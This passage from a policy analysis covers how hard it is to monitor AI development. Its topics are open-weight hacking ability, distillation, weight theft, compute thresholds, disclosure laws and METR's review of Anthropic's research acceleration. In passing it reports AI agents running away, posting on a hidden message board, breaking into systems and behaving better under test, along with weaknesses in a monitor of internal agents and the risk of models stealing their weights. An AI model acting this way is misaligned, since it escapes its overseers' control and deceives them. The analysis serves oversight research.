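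Moonshot produced these figures with its own test, and a different test can give a very different impression. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, and it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

Leaving material out of training has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse. A model taught to refuse still has the underlying ability, so removing the refusal brings it back. There is less to bring back if the model never learned the material. But once the weights are public, anybody with enough hardware can train the model on what was left out, and Moonshot's uncensored version shows that doing so would raise the score. Better software around the model might also raise it, with no change to the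 weights. Moonshot tested one version of the model on one test before release, so it can't say what the model will be able to do after other people have modified it, and it can't recall the copies if it turns out to have been wrong.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that it does not want open weights to advance the limits of hacking ability, and that Kimi remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a clearer standard than most developers offer. But the company that runs a closed model can watch for attackers and cut them off, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy, so an open model is more dangerous than an equally able closed one. The standard also allows Moonshot to release more capable models whenever the closed ones get better at hacking.

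Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one example, in which Hugging Face used an open-weight model from Z.ai to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that criminals can change their methods in a week but a hospital can't. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because it was worried about the model's hacking skills. Unlike removing data, a delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it doesn't change the model.

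### Copying a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs access to the stronger model, a model to improve (which can be an open-weight one) and enough chips for the extra training. The training makes the developer's model behave more like the stronger one, but doesn't give the developer the stronger model's weights.

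Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a commission of the US Congress that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distillation. These companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Lohn gives no measurement of how much ability the copying transferred. Lohn also could not say for certain whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. In April 2026 senators introduced a bill meant to deal with distillation.

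A model trained on another model's outputs may be good only at the things its developer asked about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If so, the weakness did not last, because further training more than doubled Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's test within months. Companies whose models are being copied can also close suspicious accounts. According to Lohn, leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models trained on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

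Distillation suits a company trying to catch up. A state programme could use it too, but would need many accounts with the company it was copying, and those accounts might reveal the programme. Small groups can use distillation on a small scale to teach an open-weight model a particular skill. None of them can distil a model that its developer uses only internally.

### Stealing the weights

An outsider can get an unreleased model only by stealing it. A thief doesn't need training data or a training run, only access to the developer's systems and enough chips to run the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that someone with unrestricted access could easily copy even a file of several terabytes. The article describes five levels of security drawn up by researchers at RAND, an American think tank. The lowest keeps out amateurs, while the highest would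 have to withstand a state agency with a thousand or more people, who could hack the developer's network, recruit its staff, tamper with its hardware and study its power use at the same time. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

Lohn thinks China has had mixed motives for stealing American models, because its companies have concentrated on cheap models that are good enough for most uses. A company that keeps a powerful model internal to prevent misuse may strengthen the motive to steal it. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so a government that wanted to know what the model could do would have had to steal it. Anthropic also held a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws that its models had found in other people's software,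 which a spy might want even more than the model.

Neither Lohn nor AI Frontiers describes a confirmed theft of a complete leading model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent thief would try to avoid detection, and the two companies that Anthropic contacted about its own break-ins had not noticed them. The most likely thieves are states and disloyal employees, though a criminal group might steal from a company with poor security. A stolen model goes out of date like any other, and the thief may lack the staff and software to improve it.

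### The dispute over small projects

All the cheap routes depend on somebody else having trained a powerful model first. Researchers disagree about whether small projects will always need such a model. Some expect algorithms to become so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. They point out that researchers have usually published their best ideas, as Google staff did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models. Small teams can also find good ideas, and about half of the algorithmic advances in the investigation that Scher cites needed very little hardware. If somebody published a method a thousand times as efficient as today's, anyone with a few servers could use it, and limits on large data centres would no longer help. Some people who hold this view therefore want to restrict the publication of research as well as the supply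 of chips.

Others think progress depends on large-scale compute. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a developer needs many large trials to learn which ideas to keep. Some improvements save a lot of computing only in very large runs. A developer also needs chips to run the finished model, whether to serve customers or to do its own research with thousands of copies. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a small project has very little of.

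Scher's figure is inconclusive because it counts every advance equally, and the half that needed more hardware may have mattered more. The figure for threefold annual improvement has a similar weakness, since most of the improvement may come from methods that help only in large runs. In that case, a small project will need more than 740 chips three years from now, though it will need fewer if somebody finds a much better algorithm.

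So far the evidence suggests that scale matters, at least for building the most capable models. No known project has trained a leading model from scratch on a few hundred chips. But small projects don't have to repeat the expensive work as long as Moonshot, Z.ai and others release comparable models for free a few months later. For now, small groups are a threat mainly because of abilities that the leading companies have already demonstrated. A dangerous new ability is more likely to appear first in a large company or a well-funded state programme. An algorithm that needed far fewer chips would change this, and records of chip sales would not reveal it.

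## Deciding which projects to monitor

A monitor can't watch everyone who owns a few servers, so it needs a rule for choosing which projects to watch. Most governments that have written such a rule use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the rule applies. Danger rises gradually, so any threshold will include some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable.

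Compute is at least measurable, and a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use, so an authority can ask for a risk assessment before the run begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high compute threshold places little burden on the rest of the industry.

### What the thresholds count

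Most existing rules count total training compute, the number of FLOP used to train a model. A thousand chips can reach the same total as ten thousand if they run ten times as long.

A threshold on computing speed applies instead to the hardware, based on how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) a group of connected chips could perform. A monitor can therefore apply it before any training starts. The rule has to specify the type of arithmetic, because 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 50 H100s doing 8-bit operations but about 100 doing 16-bit ones.

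A fine-tuning threshold applies to the compute a project uses to train an existing model further. Without one, a project could download a powerful model, fine-tune it, and truthfully report that it had done very little training.

The consequences of crossing a line also vary. Some proposals would ban the activity, while others would require the developer to get a licence first. The EU's AI Act requires only notification at first. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, and further safety duties follow. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not belong in this category. Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on duties only if they use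 more than a third of the original training compute, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties are limited to documenting the change.

American states have chosen a higher threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares laws in California and New York with a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026, and finds that all three use 10²⁶ FLOP. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from members of both parties, uses the same threshold.

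Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found specific compute thresholds in four. One is the draft treaty discussed earlier, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. In the table, a dash means the rule has no separate threshold of that kind.

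| Rule | Training a model | Computing speed | Modifying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify above 10²⁵ FLOP | – | Document above one-third of the original compute |
| California and New York laws, Illinois bill | Safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | – | – |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, if revenue exceeds $50 million | – | – |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Report above 10²⁶ FLOP | Cloud companies report above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | – |
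| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, ban above 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ | Licence if the change adds abilities |
| Aguirre | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, ban above 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ | – |
| MIRI draft treaty | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Monitored site above 16 H100-equivalents | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |

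The bans' limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for its low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. But developers have already released models that exceed it. The draft puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download either. The ban would stop people from training new models on that scale but would not remove the existing ones.

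### Three invented projects

Suppose a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and does hardly any safety testing. The training run takes a little under four months on 4,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. If the start-up sells the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission. The American state laws don't apply because the run is below 10²⁶ FLOP. Miotti and Aguirre would require licences for the chips and the training, while Al Ramiah and MIRI would ban the run.

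Now suppose a government laboratory secretly trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 H100s, which takes about five months. This is above every training threshold in the table except the two bans at 10²⁷, although the federal draft would exempt the laboratory because it has no revenue. Together, its chips can do about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would also break Miotti's ban on speed but not Aguirre's. These thresholds only help if somebody knows that the laboratory exists. A covert programme will not report itself, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute, and that no jurisdiction it compared had an independent technical way to check the figures.

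In the last project, a group of friends downloads DeepSeek-R1 and fine-tunes it on 16 H100s for five days to remove its refusals. This takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, little more than a thousandth of the compute used in the original training. They would have to fine-tune for three months to reach MIRI's ban on larger modifications, and for more than three years to reach the EU's fine-tuning threshold. Their 16 chips are also the most that MIRI would let them keep outside a monitored site. Miotti would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's abilities, however little compute they use, but removing refusals arguably just exposes abilities that the model already had.

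MIRI's hardware limit is also looser than its training limit. At the same efficiency, 16 H100s could train a new model with 10²² FLOP in about nine days, so a group could cross the approval threshold without owning enough chips to be inspected. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is banned, would take two and a half years. The hardware limit therefore makes large violations slow, but small ones could go undetected unless the group reports them or somebody informs on it.

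### Why a fixed line goes out of date

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, so it grows 100-fold in a little over three years. GPT-4 was just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, while EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly 100 times the threshold. The threshold therefore no longer singles out a few exceptional projects.

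Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If they keep improving threefold a year, as they have recently, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A monitor has to keep raising its threshold to watch only the leading companies, but keep lowering it to catch a particular dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

This is part of the disagreement between Anthropic and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In October 2026 Sacks objected to a bill that he described as written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post in which he asks whether that is still the frontier and predicts that the bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. It is no longer the frontier, as he implies, but that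 doesn't settle where the threshold should be, because a model well behind the leaders can still help someone attack a hospital's computers.

Regularly revising thresholds helps somewhat. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, and the federal draft would have officials recommend updates every year from 2028. But algorithms are improving threefold a year, so a threshold that was right at one annual review would be three times too high by the next.

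Training-compute thresholds have another weakness, which revising them can't fix. *Beyond Training* found that every current threshold ignores the compute a model uses when it answers. It concludes that training thresholds are still useful for first selecting models but can't govern what happens after training. That seems right, so a monitor needs a reason other than training compute to examine a model below the threshold.

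### Money, abilities and the developer

Several proposals set thresholds for a company's finances as well as its compute. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in start-ups, also argues for financial thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, because it fears that compliance costs would leave the market to a few large companies.

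Everyone in this argument has a financial or political interest in it. Sacks says that big companies like Anthropic can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered similar criticism in August by saying that the company tries to propose rules that slow down the leaders and spare smaller competitors, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The limits in Anthropic's framework would exempt the invented start-up. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of a proposal by OpenAI, warns that audits and tests can still impose costs that hold back a small company when it grows large enough to be covered.

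Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can pay for an audit, but a bad guide to which are dangerous. The invented start-up that neglected its safety tests has low revenue, and the secret laboratory sells nothing. California uses revenue more sensibly, to decide how much a company must report. Companies above the state's compute threshold with over $500 million in revenue have to publish a full safety framework, while those that meet only the compute threshold have to produce a simpler report (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Small companies have a lighter burden, but the authorities still learn about their models.

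A threshold based on measured abilities would track the actual danger most closely. It could cover a small model that is good at designing weapons, and a tester could apply it to any model on the internet without knowing who trained it or how. But a tester needs a model that is at least partly trained, and by then a careless developer may already have lost control of it. Khan also finds that researchers have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or an AI's ability to improve itself, or even for testing hacking and weapons abilities. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies whose models it would test. Anthropic thinks an ability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train, but it has not proposed one yet.

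Finally, a rule can cover everything a developer does, so that an unreleased model doesn't escape attention because its training run was small. Anthropic's framework partly does this by requiring risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. A rule of this kind is the best way to deal with secret models inside a known company, but it doesn't help with unknown developers or modified models. A monitor has to look for unknown developers through the hardware they use, and it can test modified models once somebody publishes them.

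### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering a hardware threshold means checking many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates of how many data centres exceed certain sizes. The table below combines these estimates with the amount of training a data centre of each size could do in 100 days at 40% of its top speed.

| Size of site | Training possible in 100 days | Data centres at least this large |
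|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 H100s | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | No estimate |

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 multiplies the number of candidate data centres by at least seven and perhaps by ninety. Most of them do ordinary computing and have few or no AI chips, but a monitor has to rule them out. The estimates also leave out buildings not labelled as data centres. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings. At 16 chips, a monitor would have to rely on sales records and informants, because it could not inspect every office with a server cupboard.

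A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore fairly easy to enforce but would miss projects that are already dangerous in the wrong hands. A threshold of 10²⁴ would catch many of those, if somebody could find them. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for reporting than for more burdensome duties, since filling in a form takes a developer little effort and gives the monitor a list to compare with chip sales. A ban or a compulsory audit at that lower threshold would need much stronger evidence of danger.

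### Three tasks for a hardware-based regime

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once there is a threshold, the monitor must control every collection of chips large enough to break the rules. They divide this work into three tasks: keeping new chips under control as they leave the factory, finding existing hidden capacity, and checking that declared sites are used only as the rules allow.

Failure at one task makes the others harder or less useful. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden capacity is limited to chips sold before the agreement began, which will gradually wear out and become obsolete. If some new chips keep going to unmonitored sites, the search has to continue indefinitely. Checks at declared sites, however good, cover only the hardware that owners choose to reveal.

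Authorities have a crude last resort for two of the tasks. They can halt chip production if they lose track of new chips, and they can cut the power to a declared site if they can't tell what it is doing. They have no such option for hidden sites, because they can't cut the power to a site they haven't found. Small sites are also harder to recognise from outside, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first task to fail as thresholds are lowered. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus mainly on checking declared sites.

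The analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. It also sets aside whether governments would admit the inspectors, and a refusal could end the scheme long before any technical problem did. Even if a monitor did all three tasks perfectly, the friends with 16 H100s and a downloaded model would be below every hardware threshold in these proposals.

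## Overseeing known developers

A company that openly trains advanced AI has offices, bank accounts and customers, so an authority can order it to explain what it is doing. The authority relies mostly on documents that the company writes about itself. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and China determine what some of these documents must contain and who can read them. A few developers also let outside evaluators look at their internal records, on terms that the developers largely set.

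### What four sets of rules require

The table compares the main duties on large developers as of December 2026. The EU's deadlines come from a code of practice that accompanies its AI Act.

| Rules | In force | What developers disclose, and to whom | When | Maximum penalty | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Model report by release, incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Research before release, military and national security uses |
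| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Yes, since January 2026 | Safety framework and release reports, to the public; incidents and internal risks, to the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | Lighter duties for companies with revenue below $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due on 1 January 2027 | Similar public documents; incidents, to a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Smaller companies, university research |
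| China's generative AI measures | Yes, since August 2023 | Security assessment and details of the algorithm, to the Cyberspace Administration | Around the public launch | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | Models not offered to the public in mainland China |

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to do this. Signing it is optional, but a company that refuses has to prove some other way that it is obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and the big Chinese developers did not sign either.

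Under the code, a developer writes a framework for managing risk and then a report on each model, justifying its release. It must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, which makes it harder to loosen the limit as a release date approaches, but it sets the limit itself. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is about as safe as one that already complies. The public gets only summaries of the framework and reports, and only when a model may be riskier than those already on sale.

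The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, a Commission spokesman replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, Euronews was describing the incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about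 the incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Regulators have begun enforcement by asking developers questions. A recall would seriously threaten a company that sells access to its model, because the company could lose the whole European market overnight. But it would do little to stop the use of an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### The American states

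California's law relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Officials may first read about a model on the day it comes out, and the law gives them no power to block its release.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million. California's maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of building a leading system, so a company has more to fear from bad publicity, provided the public finds out.

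The narrower definition of an incident matters because it could exclude events like the break-ins of 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the definition includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Both states define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could argue that the break-ins fell outside the definition, because nobody was hurt and its researchers had found the models more reckless than deceptive. OpenAI might have a harder time arguing this because of its agents' hidden message board. Both companies eventually disclosed their incidents to the public, but a less forthcoming company could have read the definition the same way and kept quiet.

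New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators accept amendments. These removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the highest penalty from $30 million to $3 million. New York still requires more than California in some ways. Developers must describe their precautions "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, and help pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will publish annual reports from 2028.

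The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with onerous rules. The department announced a task force to bring these challenges in January 2026. Lawyers have suggested it could argue that the New York law compels companies to speak or interferes with trade between states. But a presidential order can't repeal a state law, which only a court or Congress can override.

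### China

China has no single AI law. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to companies that offer such services to the public. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, needs a security assessment. The company must also file details of the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Officials can order a company to correct its service or suspend it.

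This gives the Chinese government more control over a launch than California has. But the assessment mostly covers a chatbot's answers to users, including whether they contain politically forbidden material. A developer could pass it without showing that its model would stay inside a test environment. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory that never launches anything has no duty to report under them.

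### Models used only inside a company

Most disclosure duties start when a company releases a model, and the Chinese exemption is an extreme case of this problem. Before release, a developer may use the model for months to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the model steals its own weights or sabotages the research during that time, it does so before the developer has published any of the required documents.

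Tests of public models also give a false idea of how fast a company is progressing. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Companies can also afford to use a model far more heavily than their customers do, so an outside test may understate what even a public model can do for its owner.

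Some duties do apply to internal models. A large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the summaries are now confidential, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Developers must also state in incident reports whether internal use was involved. In New York, developers will have to explain in their public frameworks how they govern internal use and protect unreleased weights.

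The summary a company sends to California is only as useful as the assessment it summarizes, and it can be truthful even if the company asked itself only easy questions. If models are now improving twice as fast as before, they also change as much in three months as they used to in six.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when its training run crosses the compute threshold, whether or not it plans to sell the model. It is less clear which duties apply after that. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company whose unreleased model does half its programming could probably defend either reading.

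Outside evaluators have sometimes gone further than the law requires. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

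### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to examine whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research. A developer whose models speed up their own development may move too quickly for anyone, including its own safety staff, to check its work.

METR's earlier evaluations were less thorough. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. The evaluators had ten working days to run a few tests of their own, and Anthropic could edit their summary before they approved it.

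This time, as Bot Mutiny describes, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but used free computing credits from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

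METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the central estimate.

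The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier results or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Some acceleration looks likely from these numbers, but they are not enough on their own to show that the pace has doubled.

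METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It found no constraint, such as a shortage of chips or data, that seemed about to slow Anthropic down. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but the company's researchers reported "signs of life".

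In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. A model's overall ability depends on both training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three. New methods require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on a tenfold increase, which is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally estimated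 a twelvefold increase, which is surprisingly close, although people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said this was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of the forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure or judge whether anything is likely to slow the company down.

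METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are valuable because they at least let readers see where evidence is missing. Without them, a company could remove the worst evidence and the report would still look complete.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Developers often promise to take safety seriously, and the share of computing power they devote to it would be one of the few numbers by which to judge that promise.

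It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may attract investors but also alarm regulators. While the assessment was under way, its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR still published the finding, which is some evidence of its independence.

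### How the company's own report compared

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which METR has criticised. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 presented its evidence mostly clearly. In May, it was harsher about a section on automated research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

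For the next report, in August, METR could compare the public version with a private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

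The public sentence was literally true of that figure, but it misled readers. The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes this rate or expects it, so a company at 1.97 and gaining speed already meets the second condition.

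METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing, because of what it expected from future models.

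METR, an outside reviewer, found a misleading statement that the public could not have found. Anthropic changed its position soon afterwards, though it might have done so anyway. But METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic chose to share the private version.

### Late reports and dependent evaluators

Most of the laws let developers assess themselves first, and those under pressure to release have a reason to be lenient. Checking a developer's assessment against the underlying evidence takes months of skilled work, as METR's case shows, and few organisations can do it.

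A reporting deadline does not prevent late disclosure if the developer is slow to discover the incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers it. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and the company found it in August, so even a report filed on time would have come seven months after the break-in. A shorter deadline, like New York's, would not have helped. A duty to search the logs regularly might have, and it would also remove the advantage a developer gets from not looking.

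Evaluators have a different problem because they depend on companies to invite them back. METR is funded by donations, and its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't remove. One member of METR's Anthropic team had been discussing a job with the company and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. But donations don't remove METR's dependence on companies for access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

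Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also says that Anthropic has begun giving METR access similar to an employee's, and is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Having several evaluators helps a little, since a company that drops one for being too critical will have to explain why. But as long as the company decides what each evaluator may see, all of them depend on it for access, which is the most important kind of operational dependence.

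Even with good access, behavioural tests can mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on developers. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand technical access to it, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission still needs people with the expertise to do these evaluations. METR already gives the AI Office technical help, so some of the same experts may work for both developers and the regulator, and the AI Office will have to watch for conflicts of interest.

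### Opening up the research

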